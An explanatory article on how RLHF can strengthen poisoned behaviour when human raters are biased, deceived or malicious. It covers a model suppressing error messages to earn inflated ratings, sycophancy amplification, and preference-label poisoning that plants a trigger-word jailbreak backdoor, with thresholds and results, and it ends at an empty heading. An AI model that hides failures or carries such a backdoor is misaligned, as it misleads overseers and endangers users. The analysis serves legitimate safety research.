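# Why RLHF can reinforce poisoned behaviour when human raters are biased or deceived

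## How human ratings train a language model, and how a rating can be wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers first train the model on a very large body of writing, a step called pretraining. This teaches it to continue a passage plausibly, which is a different skill from answering a question well or refusing to help with a crime. Nobody can write a formula for helpfulness for a computer to maximise, but people can usually tell which of two answers they prefer, and RLHF turns many such choices into a training signal.

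The outcome of RLHF depends on which answers the raters choose. Suppose a model has picked up a harmful habit, perhaps because somebody tampered with its training data. If the raters like the answers this habit produces, RLHF will strengthen the habit it is supposed to remove, even when the training process works as designed.

### From ratings to rewards

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) divides RLHF into four stages, which often overlap in practice. In the first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with good responses and train the pretrained model to imitate those responses. Researchers write π(y | x) for the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x, and call π the policy. SFT adjusts the policy to make the example responses as probable as possible. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson,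 Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 24,500 examples for this stage, including 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. After SFT, a model can hold a conversation, but its answers are still unreliable.

A rater is anyone whose judgement of the model's responses is used in training, whether a paid worker or an ordinary user. The model writes two responses to the same prompt, and the rater picks the one they think is better. Suppose the prompt asks for a script that downloads a weekly report from a company server, and the server's security certificate, the file that proves the server is genuine, has expired. Response A switches off the certificate check and downloads the report. Response B leaves the check on, stops, and explains how to renew the certificate. A gets the user the file, but B is better because A lets anyone who can intercept the connection from then on substitute a file of their own.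 The rater's choice becomes a preference label, which records the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one, but not the rater's reasons.

Developers sometimes have the same person write a prompt and judge the responses. In a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, a single worker wrote each prompt and ranked the two responses to it. Rando and Tramèr worked with this dataset, as did Sanderson's team. Rando and Tramèr note that splitting the two jobs would make the process more robust, but that Anthropic did not try it because one worker per prompt had given good results.

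A policy generates far more text during training than people could read, so the third stage builds a substitute for the rater. This reward model is typically a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a number, r(x, y), for a prompt and a response. Developers fit it to the preference labels with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking by paired comparison. The Bradley-Terry model sets the probability that a rater prefers response y⁺ to response y⁻ at σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then minimises

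$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)\big].$$

This loss is large when the rejected response scores above the chosen one, and close to zero when the chosen one scores far higher. Equal scores correspond to a 50% chance of winning the comparison, a lead of one point to 73%, and a lead of two points to 88%. The formula also converts votes into scores. If 80% of raters choose response A, the best-fitting lead for A is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4 points, regardless of what A contains. Real reward models only approximate this. Rando and Tramèr trained one on untampered labels, and it agreed with the human choice in 73% of test pairs, which they consider a very strong result for that dataset.

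In the last stage the developers train the policy against the reward model's scores. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's current responses, which rises when the policy gives high-scoring responses more often. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model. KL divergence is the average, over the policy's responses, of the natural logarithm of how many times likelier each response has become since SFT. A response that is ten times as likely as before therefore loses about 2.3β points of reward each time it appears. Without some such penalty, the policy could start producing strange text that the reward model overrates. The KL coefficient β sets the strength of this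 penalty, so a low β means stronger optimisation for reward. Notation varies, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) puts 1/β in front of the penalty, so a large β in its formulas means strong optimisation.

The standard algorithm for this stage is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It samples responses from the policy, scores them, and makes the ones that scored better than expected more probable. The scores come from the reward model's predictions of what raters would approve, not from the raters themselves.

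### Other routes from a judgement to a model

Developers can use a reward model without changing the policy. In best-of-N selection, they sample N responses to a prompt, score each one with the reward model, and show the user the one that scores highest. If a certain kind of response makes up 5% of the model's output, there is a 56% chance that it appears at least once in 16 samples. If the reward model ranks that kind highest, the user sees it 56% of the time rather than 5%.

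Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference labels, without a separate reward model. At the exact optimum of the objective above, the reward of a response equals β log[π(y | x)/π_SFT(y | x)] plus a constant that is the same for every response to a given prompt. Developers therefore use this expression as the reward in the Bradley-Terry loss. Each label raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, so a wrong label directly trains the policy to favour the wrong response.

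Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) trains on single responses labelled good or bad, such as those rated with a thumbs-up button, instead of pairs. It uses the same implied reward as DPO but compares it with a reference point, an estimate of how far the policy as a whole has drifted from the starting model. Training moves the rewards of approved responses above that point and those of disapproved responses below it, with diminishing effect far from it. The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who described how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point.

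Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a replacement for PPO. It samples a group of responses to one prompt, scores them all, and raises the probability of those above the group's average while lowering the rest. The scores can come from a rule, such as whether a program passes its tests. Sanderson and colleagues consider only this version and judge it essentially immune to corrupted preference data, because it uses no outside labels. They are right about labels, but a rule can also approve the wrong thing. A test that checks only whether the report arrived would pass response A and fail response B. Shapira and colleagues class this as an error in specifying the reward, which they distinguish from a reward model accurately learning what raters like. Where no rule is available, developers can have another language model judge the responses against written criteria. That model takes the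 rater's place, and it too can miss a disabled check or lean towards whatever its own training favoured.

### What laboratories disclose in 2026

AI companies still use human ratings but publish little about how much the ratings influence training. Anthropic reports in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it engages workers through data-work platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data for reinforcement learning among the model's training text. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* both include human-preference data in the post-training dataset. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6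 Astra* (2026) covers material that experienced professionals created to represent real knowledge work. It does not mention ratings or preference labels, though this does not prove that OpenAI uses none.

Ordinary users may also be a source of ratings. Anthropic may train on a chat when someone sends feedback through the thumbs buttons. Google trains on chats with its Gemini apps, with consent where the law requires it, and OpenAI may train on ChatGPT and Codex interactions, subject to the user's settings. None of the three companies specifies whether it uses a thumbs-up as a reward or only trains on the text of the chat. They also give no figure for how much of the training signal comes from people and how much from tests or AI judges. This makes it hard to know how far an experiment on plain RLHF applies to a commercial model.

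### Four ways to approve the wrong script

If a rater chooses response A, the script with the check switched off, the label is wrong, and the cause of the error matters a good deal.

A rating can be wrong because the rater was tired and clicked on the wrong box. Errors of this sort favour no response in particular. If 90% of careful raters would choose response B, and a random fifth of all clicks land on the response the rater did not intend, B still wins 74% of the labels. Its lead in the reward model shrinks from 2.2 points to about 1.0 but does not change sign. Random error mostly makes the labels less informative. It can do real damage where only a few labels bear on a question, because a handful of mistakes may outvote the correct labels, and the remedy is to collect more labels.

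Collecting more labels does not correct bias. A biased rater consistently favours a feature that does not make a response better, such as length or agreement with the user. If the prompt had complained that certificate checks are a pointless nuisance, response A would go along with the complaint and response B would contradict it. A rater who likes agreeable answers may choose A even after seeing what it does. Other raters with the same bias will do the same, so their labels only make the reward model more confident in the wrong ordering. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour agreement because they share the user's opinion, or because they find an agreeing answer more supportive even when they don't share it. They conjecture that the problem is worse when the same person writes the prompt and labels the responses, as was done for Anthropic's public dataset.

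A deceived rater approves response A because of a false belief about it, and would have chosen response B had they known the truth. For example, they run the script and get the report, but don't notice the line that turned off the check. The deception need not be intentional, since a response can mislead just by looking right. Deception can also overlap with bias. A rater who sides with the user because both are misinformed about certificates fits Shapira and colleagues' account of bias, but would also change their mind on learning the facts, as a deceived rater would.

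A malicious rater knows what response A does and chooses it so that later versions of the model will write more scripts like it. Unlike the other raters, this one can pick prompts that are likely to produce the bad response, and can keep the false labels consistent.

All four raters produce the same record of the prompt, with A chosen and B rejected, and the Bradley-Terry loss has no term for a rater's motive. But the cases need different remedies. If the developers highlighted every disabled security check before asking for a verdict, they would correct the deceived rater's label but not change the malicious rater's.

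### Where the bad response comes from

Raters can approve response A only after the model writes it. The model may have learned to write it without anyone intending harm, since plenty of public code switches off certificate checks to get a job done, and a model trained on that code can learn to do the same. A poisoned behaviour is a harmful or false behaviour that corrupted data or corrupted feedback has put into a model or made more likely, so this habit counts as one if ratings make it more frequent, even if no one planted it.

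Deliberate corruption can begin with the training text. Sanderson and colleagues observe that developers often get instruction and preference data from third parties and cannot fully verify it. An attacker who slips examples into the pretraining or fine-tuning data can teach the model a behaviour directly, because at those stages the model learns by imitation. To hide the behaviour, the attacker can make it a backdoor, which appears only when the prompt contains a particular cue, called the trigger. A model with a backdoor writes safe scripts when the trigger is absent, as it normally will be during testing. Most raters therefore never see the bad response and can neither mark it down nor approve it.

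Falsifying labels is a less direct method. Rando and Tramèr study a malicious rater who can write prompts, with or without a trigger, and choose between the responses. They assume that developers reuse the same prompts in the final stage, so the attacker still influences what the policy is trained on there, but the reward model now does the scoring. The attacker can't write the responses at any stage, so false labels can promote only what the model already produces at least occasionally. This restriction is weak early in training, when raters are judging a model that has had little or no safety training.

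A user of a finished product can also reinforce a bad response by wording a request to elicit it and then approving it. The user needs no access to the training data, only an account whose feedback the developer trains on.

However the response arises, RLHF makes matters worse only if four things happen in turn: the model produces the response, a rater approves it, the reward model generalises the approval to other prompts and responses, and optimisation makes the response more common. Any of these steps can fail. If most raters spot the disabled check, the reward model learns to give it low scores and RLHF removes the habit. The reward model might also associate the approval with an innocent feature of response A, such as its brevity, in which case RLHF makes short scripts more common. If β is high enough, the policy hardly changes, whatever the scores are. Shapira and colleagues work out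 mathematically when the last step happens. Rando and Tramèr found it easy to corrupt the reward model but surprisingly hard to carry the corruption into the policy.

This process can also create a feedback loop. Developers have raters label the output of successive versions of a model, so if one round of training makes a response more common, raters see it more often in the next round.

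## The theory: when wrong ratings make a bad response more common

Suppose raters have approved a bad response and the reward model has learned to score it highly. For an idealised form of RLHF, Shapira and colleagues work out exactly how optimisation then changes the probability of that response. They study sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's false belief, but their formulas apply to any behaviour that a response either shows or doesn't, such as switching off a certificate check.

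### How optimisation moves probabilities

If the policy can take any shape at all, the one that maximises the RLHF objective is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big].$$

Each response's new probability is its starting probability multiplied by a weight that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescaled by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to 1. The optimisation strength is 1/β. At β = 0.2, a reward one point higher than a rival's multiplies a response's odds against that rival by e⁵, or about 148. A response with a starting probability of zero stays at zero.

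Now let g(x, y) equal 1 if a response shows the bad behaviour and 0 if it does not. The change in how often the policy shows the behaviour is

$$\Pr_{\pi^*}(g=1)-\Pr_{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}}(g=1)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}}\big(g(x,y),\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big).$$

The covariance is positive when, among the responses the SFT model already gives, those with the behaviour tend to have larger weights than those without it. This can happen even if raters don't like the behaviour itself. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a model whose better answers tended to contain the word "AI". They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rank the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. PPO and DPO then raised the share of answers containing the word from 19% to practically 100%.

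Because g takes only two values, the covariance simplifies. Write p for the base frequency, m₁ for the average weight e^{r/β} among responses with the bad behaviour, and m₀ for the average weight among the rest. These averages are called exponential moments of the reward. The change in frequency is then

$$p^*-p=\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z(x)},\qquad\text{or, in odds,}\qquad \frac{p^*}{1-p^*}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{m_1}{m_0}.$$

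The behaviour becomes more common exactly when m₁ exceeds m₀. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the model shows the behaviour half the time, and shrinks towards zero when it nearly always or nearly never does. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model that gives the correct answer high probability, whatever the user believes, has almost no sycophancy to amplify. This holds for moderate optimisation, but m₁/m₀ has no upper limit, and a large enough ratio can make the behaviour common even when p is very small.

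When optimisation is weak, e^{r/β} is close to 1 + r/β, and the frequency of the bad behaviour changes by about p(1 − p)Δ/β, where the reward gap Δ is the average reward of responses with the bad behaviour minus the average reward of the others. Light optimisation therefore makes the behaviour more common if Δ is positive and less common if Δ is negative. Stronger optimisation gives more weight to the highest scores in each group, so a few high scores can move the frequency in the opposite direction.

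Best-of-N selection works similarly. It changes the frequency by N · Cov(g, U^{N−1}), where U is the share of the model's own responses that score no higher than the given response. Only the ranking of responses matters, so doubling every reward has no effect, whereas in RLHF it has the same effect as halving β. The best-of-N formula also describes the actual sampling procedure, except when scores tie, while the RLHF formula describes an optimum that PPO only approaches.

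### A worked example

Suppose the SFT model writes the insecure script in 10% of its answers, which is odds of 1 to 9. Raters who compare an insecure script with a secure one choose the insecure one 60% of the time. A perfectly fitted Bradley-Terry model scores the insecure script higher by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41 points. For simplicity, we assume that all insecure scripts have the same score and all secure scripts have another, so the ratio m₁/m₀ is 1.5 raised to the power 1/β.

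At an optimisation strength of 5, the odds grow by a factor of 1.5⁵, or 7.6, from 0.11 to 0.84, so the model writes the insecure script 46% of the time. At strength 10, the odds grow by a factor of 58 and the model writes it 87% of the time.

| Base frequency | Raters preferring the insecure script | Frequency at strength 5 | Frequency at strength 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 46% | 87% |
| 10% | 40% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
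| 0.01% | 60% | 0.08% | 0.6% |

If a fifth of the raters switch from favouring the insecure script to objecting to it, RLHF nearly eliminates the script instead of making it more common. The trained model also doesn't reproduce the split among its raters. Although four in ten object to the insecure script, the model trained at strength 10 still produces it seven times out of eight.

In the last row, the behaviour starts out very rare. RLHF multiplies its odds by the same factors as before, but it still appears in less than 1% of answers, and reaching half would take a strength of about 23. The actual danger is even smaller, because the calculation uses a reward model that matches the raters' preference exactly. In 10,000 comparisons on this prompt, the insecure script would appear about twice, so raters would have almost no chance to approve it.

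### From raters' choices to a reward gap

Real insecure scripts differ from one another, and raters won't favour them all by the same margin. Shapira and colleagues therefore look at mixed pairs, in which one response shows the bad behaviour and the other does not. For each mixed pair they take the share P of raters who choose the bad response, turn it into log-odds, and average over the SFT model's responses:

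$$B(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y_1}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\left[\ln\frac{P(y_1\succ y_0)}{1-P(y_1\succ y_0)}\right],$$

where y₁ is a bad response and y₀ a good one. They call B the mixed-pair bias statistic. If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model and the labels are unlimited, B is equal to the reward gap.

The reward gap can be negative even when most raters prefer the bad response. Vote shares lie between 0 and 1, but log-odds have no limits, so a few heavy losses can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose that 90% of the insecure scripts are tidy and beat secure ones 60% of the time, while the other 10% are visibly reckless and lose 99% of the time. Raters choose the insecure script in 54% of mixed pairs. The tidy scripts score 0.41 above the secure ones and the reckless ones score 4.6 below. The average gap is therefore −0.09, and very light optimisation makes insecure scripts slightly rarer. Shapira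 and colleagues prove that such cases exist for any majority short of unanimity.

This offers little protection in practice. The reckless scripts pull down the average, but their frequency can't fall below zero. Above a strength of roughly 0.1, the tidy scripts gain more frequency than the reckless ones lose. At strength 5, insecure scripts reach 43% of answers, close to the 46% in the simple example.

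The opposite arrangement is more worrying. If raters reject most insecure scripts by 60 to 40 but choose a polished tenth of them 99% of the time, the secure script still wins 54% of mixed pairs. A developer who counted votes would see nothing wrong, but the reward gap is positive. At a strength of only 1, insecure scripts rise from 10% to 54% of answers, and nearly all the insecure ones are polished.

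Human choices also may not fit any set of scores. Shapira and colleagues construct four responses with win rates so inconsistent that B is +0.32 while the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model has a reward gap of −0.07. They also show that if all actual and predicted win rates lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the reward model's predictions for mixed pairs are off by ε on average, the reward gap is at least B − ε/(δ(1 − δ)). With win rates between 10% and 90%, a uniform 60% preference for the bad response guarantees a positive gap as long as the average error is below 3.6 percentage points.

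The theory assumes conditions that no developer meets: unlimited labels, a reward model flexible enough to learn any scores, and a policy that reaches the exact optimum. A real policy uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on one prompt changes its answers to others. The formula for the optimal policy holds for any reward, even a badly learned one, but the link from votes to the reward gap holds only if learning is nearly perfect. The theory therefore predicts the direction of a change more reliably than its size.

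### Positive gaps in public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour sycophancy. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer with "Are you sure?". For each prompt, they generated 64 responses under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate. They scored the responses with three public reward models trained on human comparisons, ranging from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The responses generated to support the user had a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three models and slightly larger when the user challenged an answer.

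They next applied best-of-N selection to a different model's answers. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on prompts with a negative gap. A PPO-trained version of the same model was also more sycophantic than the SFT version it started from.

The best-of-N result mostly confirms the mathematics, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and then picked the answers. It does show that a gap measured on one model's responses carries over to another's. The 30–40% figure is less certain. The two instructions may have changed the responses' tone as well as their content, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have favoured an encouraging style rather than agreement. They also collected no human votes on these responses, so the test can't show whether biased raters caused the gaps. On most prompts, accurate answers scored higher, so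 RLHF with these reward models would have reduced sycophancy there.

### Why random errors fade and shared errors do not

Random errors weaken a preference but don't reverse it unless they flip more than half of the labels. If 80% of raters prefer the secure script and 20% of labels flip at random, the secure script still wins 68% of the labels. At strength 5, RLHF then reduces the insecure script from 10% of answers to 0.3%, compared with 0.01% if no labels flip. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) analyses a version of DPO that corrects for a known flip rate ε. It shows that the flips raise the bound on how far the trained policy falls short of the optimal one by a factor of order 1/(1 − 2ε), which is about 1.7 when 20% of labels flip and 5 when 40% do.

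*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) reports the same contrast in an experiment on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small language model. It compares the average training update under faulty rewards with the update under correct ones, on a scale where 1 means they point the same way. Randomly flipping up to 30% of the rewards left the figure at 1. Rewarding length alone, which causes an error in the same direction on every prompt, lowered it to −0.415, so training moved partly backwards.

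A malicious rater can confine the errors to a few prompts. Suppose that 1% of prompts contain a trigger and the rater reverses every label on them. Across all prompts, 79.4% of labels still favour the secure script, compared with 80% before, so a check of overall label quality would be unlikely to detect the change. On the triggered prompts, 80% of labels favour the insecure script. The covariance formula applies to each prompt separately, so at strength 5 the policy writes the insecure script in 99% of its answers to triggered prompts and in 0.01% of its other answers. This assumes that the reward model learns to recognise the trigger from 1% of the labels, which the theory doesn't guarantee.

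*Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) analyses feedback that is biased in only a small share of contexts. If developers can reliably flag those contexts, they can concentrate their questions there and work out the true reward. The upper limit on the number of questions they need doubles when the share of biased contexts halves. Developers can't do this when the trigger is hidden, because only the attacker knows which prompts to flag.

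Errors can also be systematic without an attacker. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose, as an untested hypothesis, that raters under sustained stress come to prefer responses that offer immediate emotional acknowledgement and unconditional validation. Most of the evidence they cite on stress concerns content moderators, and they have no measurements of how stress affects preference labels. But their account of how such a bias would spread is sound whatever its cause.

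If stress affects a share f of the labels and shifts the preference in those labels by δ, the overall preference shifts by fδ, however many labels the developers collect. For example, a shift of 15 percentage points in a fifth of the labels moves an even split to 53%. This gives the favoured response a reward lead of 0.12 points, which multiplies its odds by 1.8 at strength 5 and by 3.3 at strength 10.

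Raters who share a leaning produce this shift even if they don't influence one another. Correlation between raters does a different kind of harm by reducing the amount of information in their labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF raters.

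Developers often check labels by measuring how well raters agree, but this won't reveal an error that the raters share. Panels of AI judges have the same weakness, since combining several judges cannot by itself filter out errors that all of them accept, according to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026).

### Raters who see only part of the work

A deceived rater's preferences depend on what the rater can see and on what they assume about the rest. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model an assistant that runs commands on a computer while the rater reads only a log. Write s for everything that happened, G(s) for its true value, and O(s) for the log. Different histories can leave the same log, so the rater has a belief B(s′ | O(s)), which gives a probability to each history s′ that might lie behind it. The rater values the log at the average over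 these possibilities:

$$G_{\mathrm{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B\big(s'\mid O(s)\big)\,G(s').$$

The rater then chooses between two logs according to the Bradley-Terry model, with G_obs as the score. Standard RLHF treats the choice as a judgement of what really happened, so with unlimited comparisons the reward model learns G_obs instead of G. Optimisation then maximises J_obs, the average of G_obs over the policy's behaviour, when it should maximise J, the average of G. DPO has the same problem because it learns from the same choices.

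The rater overestimates a history by E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G) and underestimates it by E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs). Lang and colleagues use the averages of these errors to define two failures, each relative to some reference policy:

- A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error is higher and its J_obs is higher too. It looks better while leading the rater to overrate it more.
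- A policy shows overjustification if its average underestimation error is lower but its J is also lower. It gives up real value to correct the rater's pessimism.

They illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they have done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

Their main theorem compares the policy that maximises J_obs with the one that maximises true value, J. If neither is optimal by the other's measure, the J_obs-optimal policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof uses the fact that, for any policy, J_obs equals J plus the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. A policy with a higher J_obs and a lower J must therefore have more overestimation or less underestimation. Li, Liu and colleagues explain in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially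 Observable Games* (2026) that the worse policy must gain at least as much from the rater's errors as it loses in true value.

#### The hidden error log

In the paper's main example, the assistant has earned 1 point by installing a graphics driver. It can now stop, or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. Success adds 10 points and a visible failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also suppress error messages during the attempt, in which case a failure subtracts 5 + r points.

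A log that mentions only the driver now has two explanations. The assistant may have stopped there, for a total of 1 point, or it may have tried CUDA, failed and hidden the error, for a total of −4 − r. A rater who gives the second explanation a probability of p_H values the log at 1 − p_H(5 + r). A visible failure leaves a total of −4. The hidden failure therefore looks better than the visible one whenever

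$$p_H<\frac{5}{5+r}.$$

If r is 1, RLHF favours honest logging only when raters are more than 83% sure that a silent log conceals a failure. If r is 45, meaning that raters mind concealment much more, being just over 10% sure is enough.

If an installation succeeds half the time, with r = 1 and p_H = 50%, honest logging is worth 3.5 points on average and hiding errors is worth 3.0. But the rater sees an average of 4.5 points from the assistant that hides errors, an overestimate called deceptive inflation, and RLHF rewards the assistant based on that higher figure.

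Making raters more suspicious does not always help. If the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, the assistant should stop after the driver and take its 1 point. But a rater who is 90% sure that a log showing only the driver hides a failed installation values that log at −4.4. An openly logged attempt averages −2.5, which is worse than stopping but looks better to this rater. RLHF therefore leads to overjustification: the assistant attempts an installation that will probably fail, because the open log shows that it is hiding nothing. When the chance of success is above zero but below one third, no level of suspicion leads RLHF to the right policy, because stopping always looks worse than trying with errors suppressed, which leaves either the same log or a visible success.

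Lang and colleagues checked these results with a simulated rater, and training switched between hiding and honest logging exactly at the predicted threshold. In a second example, about an installer that is silent when it succeeds, the simulation matched the theory in all but four settings. Because the simulated rater satisfies the theory's assumptions, these checks test the derivation but provide little evidence about people.

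If developers knew what raters believed, they could build those beliefs into the training. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated settings where ordinary RLHF failed, and their method found the best policy in three of them, once by luck. But raters with different values can make identical choices. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so developers can never learn from a rater's choices how much the rater minds the suppression. The developers would also have to describe the beliefs correctly. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) treats ordinary RLHF as the case where developers describe them wrongly, by assuming that the rater's beliefs match reality, and training again learns G_obs. Li and colleagues add that beliefs specified by hand don't transfer to open-ended tasks.

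#### What the model of the rater leaves out

Real people do not average over complete histories of what a computer did. Lang and colleagues consider their rater an optimistic assumption and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad. But the rater is more gullible than a person might be in one respect, because its belief stays fixed as the model changes. After training in the first example, there would be a failure behind every silent log, and a rater who noticed the pattern would stop approving them. Lang and colleagues show that J_obs would equal J if the rater knew the policy and reasoned perfectly.

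The theory also leaves out two ways a real assistant could do harm. In the theory, the log depends only on what happened, so the assistant cannot mislead the rater by falsely describing its work. The theory also counts only value within the interaction, and *RLHS* (2025) points out that it therefore ignores what happens when users act on what they were told.

Lang and colleagues' main theorem has no KL penalty or starting model, so it doesn't account for base frequency. Shapira and colleagues' formula includes both, and J_obs can be used as its reward for each course of action. In the first example, hiding errors appears to score 1 point higher than honest logging (4.5 against 3.5). At an optimisation strength of 5, an assistant that began by suppressing errors in 1% of its attempts would do so in 60% of them, while one that never suppressed errors would not start.

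## Experiments in which preference labels are deliberately falsified

In the earlier calculation, a malicious rater reversed every label on the 1% of prompts that contained a trigger, and the trained policy then wrote the insecure script in 99% of its answers to those prompts. The calculation assumed that the reward model would learn to recognise the trigger and that the policy would reach its optimum. Since 2023, researchers have tested these assumptions by falsifying part of a preference dataset and training on it. A few hundred false labels can be enough to corrupt a reward model. Changing the policy's behaviour is harder, and in most of the experiments it happens only when several per cent of the labels are false.

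### A rater with a secret word

Much of the later work starts from an experiment that Rando and Tramèr published in 2023. Their attacker is one of the people who rate responses, and wants a backdoor that makes the model comply with any harmful request when the prompt contains a trigger. Without the trigger, the model should stay as safe as before, so that nobody looks for a problem. The attacker writes harmful prompts, adds the trigger at the end, and labels the more harmful of the two responses as the better one.

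Hiring raters was too expensive, so Rando and Tramèr simulated the attacker with the harmlessness part of Anthropic's public dataset, about 42,500 comparisons. In a random share of these, they added the trigger to the prompt and swapped the chosen and rejected responses. They trained reward models from Meta's open-weight LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and tested each on about 2,200 new comparisons, with and without the trigger. The table shows the share of test comparisons in which the reward model scored the harmless response higher.

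| False labels | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

The 0.5% row corresponds to 212 comparisons, few enough for one person to label. An accuracy below 50% means the reward model scores the harmful response higher more often than not. Reversing all of the 7B model's original judgements would give an accuracy of 26.7%, so the reversal is almost complete with 5% of labels falsified. Adding more false labels mainly widens the gap in score between the harmful response and the harmless one.

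The attacker doesn't need much skill at this stage. Rando and Tramèr also tried falsifying only the comparisons whose two responses differed most in harmfulness. This worked slightly worse than choosing comparisons at random when 0.5% of the data was falsified, and was clearly better only at 3%. They tried six other triggers, including a single character, and all had similar effects on the reward model.

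They then trained policies of both sizes with PPO, using the corrupted 7B reward models. For each of 224 test prompts, they generated one answer with the trigger and one without, and scored both with a reward model trained on honest labels. The backdoor appeared only once 5% of the labels were false, and it was stronger at 10%. Five percent is about 2,100 comparisons, ten times as many as were enough to corrupt the reward model. The larger policy was no more resistant than the smaller one.

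Running PPO over the prompts twice instead of once lowered the threshold to 3%, although this backdoor was weaker than the one at 5%. Falsifying labels only for conversations about murder also lowered the threshold to 3%, but the trigger then worked well on that topic and not on most others.

RLHF also made the backdoor more general. When Rando and Tramèr trained 7B models on the same corrupted data, the trigger unlocked harmful answers to unfamiliar prompts after PPO, but not after SFT alone. Developers use RLHF partly because it can extend safe behaviour from a limited number of examples to new situations, and here it extended the harmful behaviour in the same way.

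### Why the policy is harder to corrupt

PPO can reinforce only the answers that the policy produces. Suppose the policy gives a harmful answer to 1% of triggered prompts when PPO begins. With 0.5% of the data falsified, one pass through the prompts includes 212 with the trigger and produces about two harmful answers that earn a high reward. With 5% falsified, it produces about 21 such answers. The formula for the optimal policy does not account for this limit, because it describes where training would end if the policy could sample every response as often as necessary.

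Honest prompts also work against the attacker, because the policy uses the same parameters for every prompt. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the reward model rewards harmful answers on only one prompt in 200 and penalises them on the other 199. Unless the policy has already learned to treat triggered prompts differently, training on the honest prompts will make harmful answers rarer on triggered prompts too. More false labels help the attacker both by making the trigger appear more often during PPO and by increasing the advantage that the corrupted reward model gives harmful answers. Rando and Tramèr suggest that the resistance to poisoning may also come from the method's ability to handle disagreement. Honest raters often disagree about this dataset, and a method that copes with that may also cope with a few malicious labels.

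Ordinary evaluation misses the damage because developers don't know the trigger. In the table, accuracy without the trigger is as high with 10% of the labels falsified as with none. The average reward for the policies' answers to ordinary prompts also stayed the same. Searching the data for harmful prompts and responses wouldn't reveal the poisoning, since a harmlessness dataset contains them by design.

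Even checking the labels directly would reveal little. If developers had a trustworthy reward model that agreed with 73% of honest labels, reversing 5% of the labels would lower its agreement with the whole dataset to about 71%, a drop they could easily mistake for ordinary disagreement among raters.

A reward model can be corrupted even when the policy trained on it passes its tests, including tests with the trigger. At poisoning rates between 0.5% and 4%, Rando and Tramèr's reward models were badly corrupted but the policies were not. If a developer later used such a reward model for best-of-N selection, the model would choose among finished answers directly, without the PPO stage that had resisted the attack.

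### Behaviours that the model already shows

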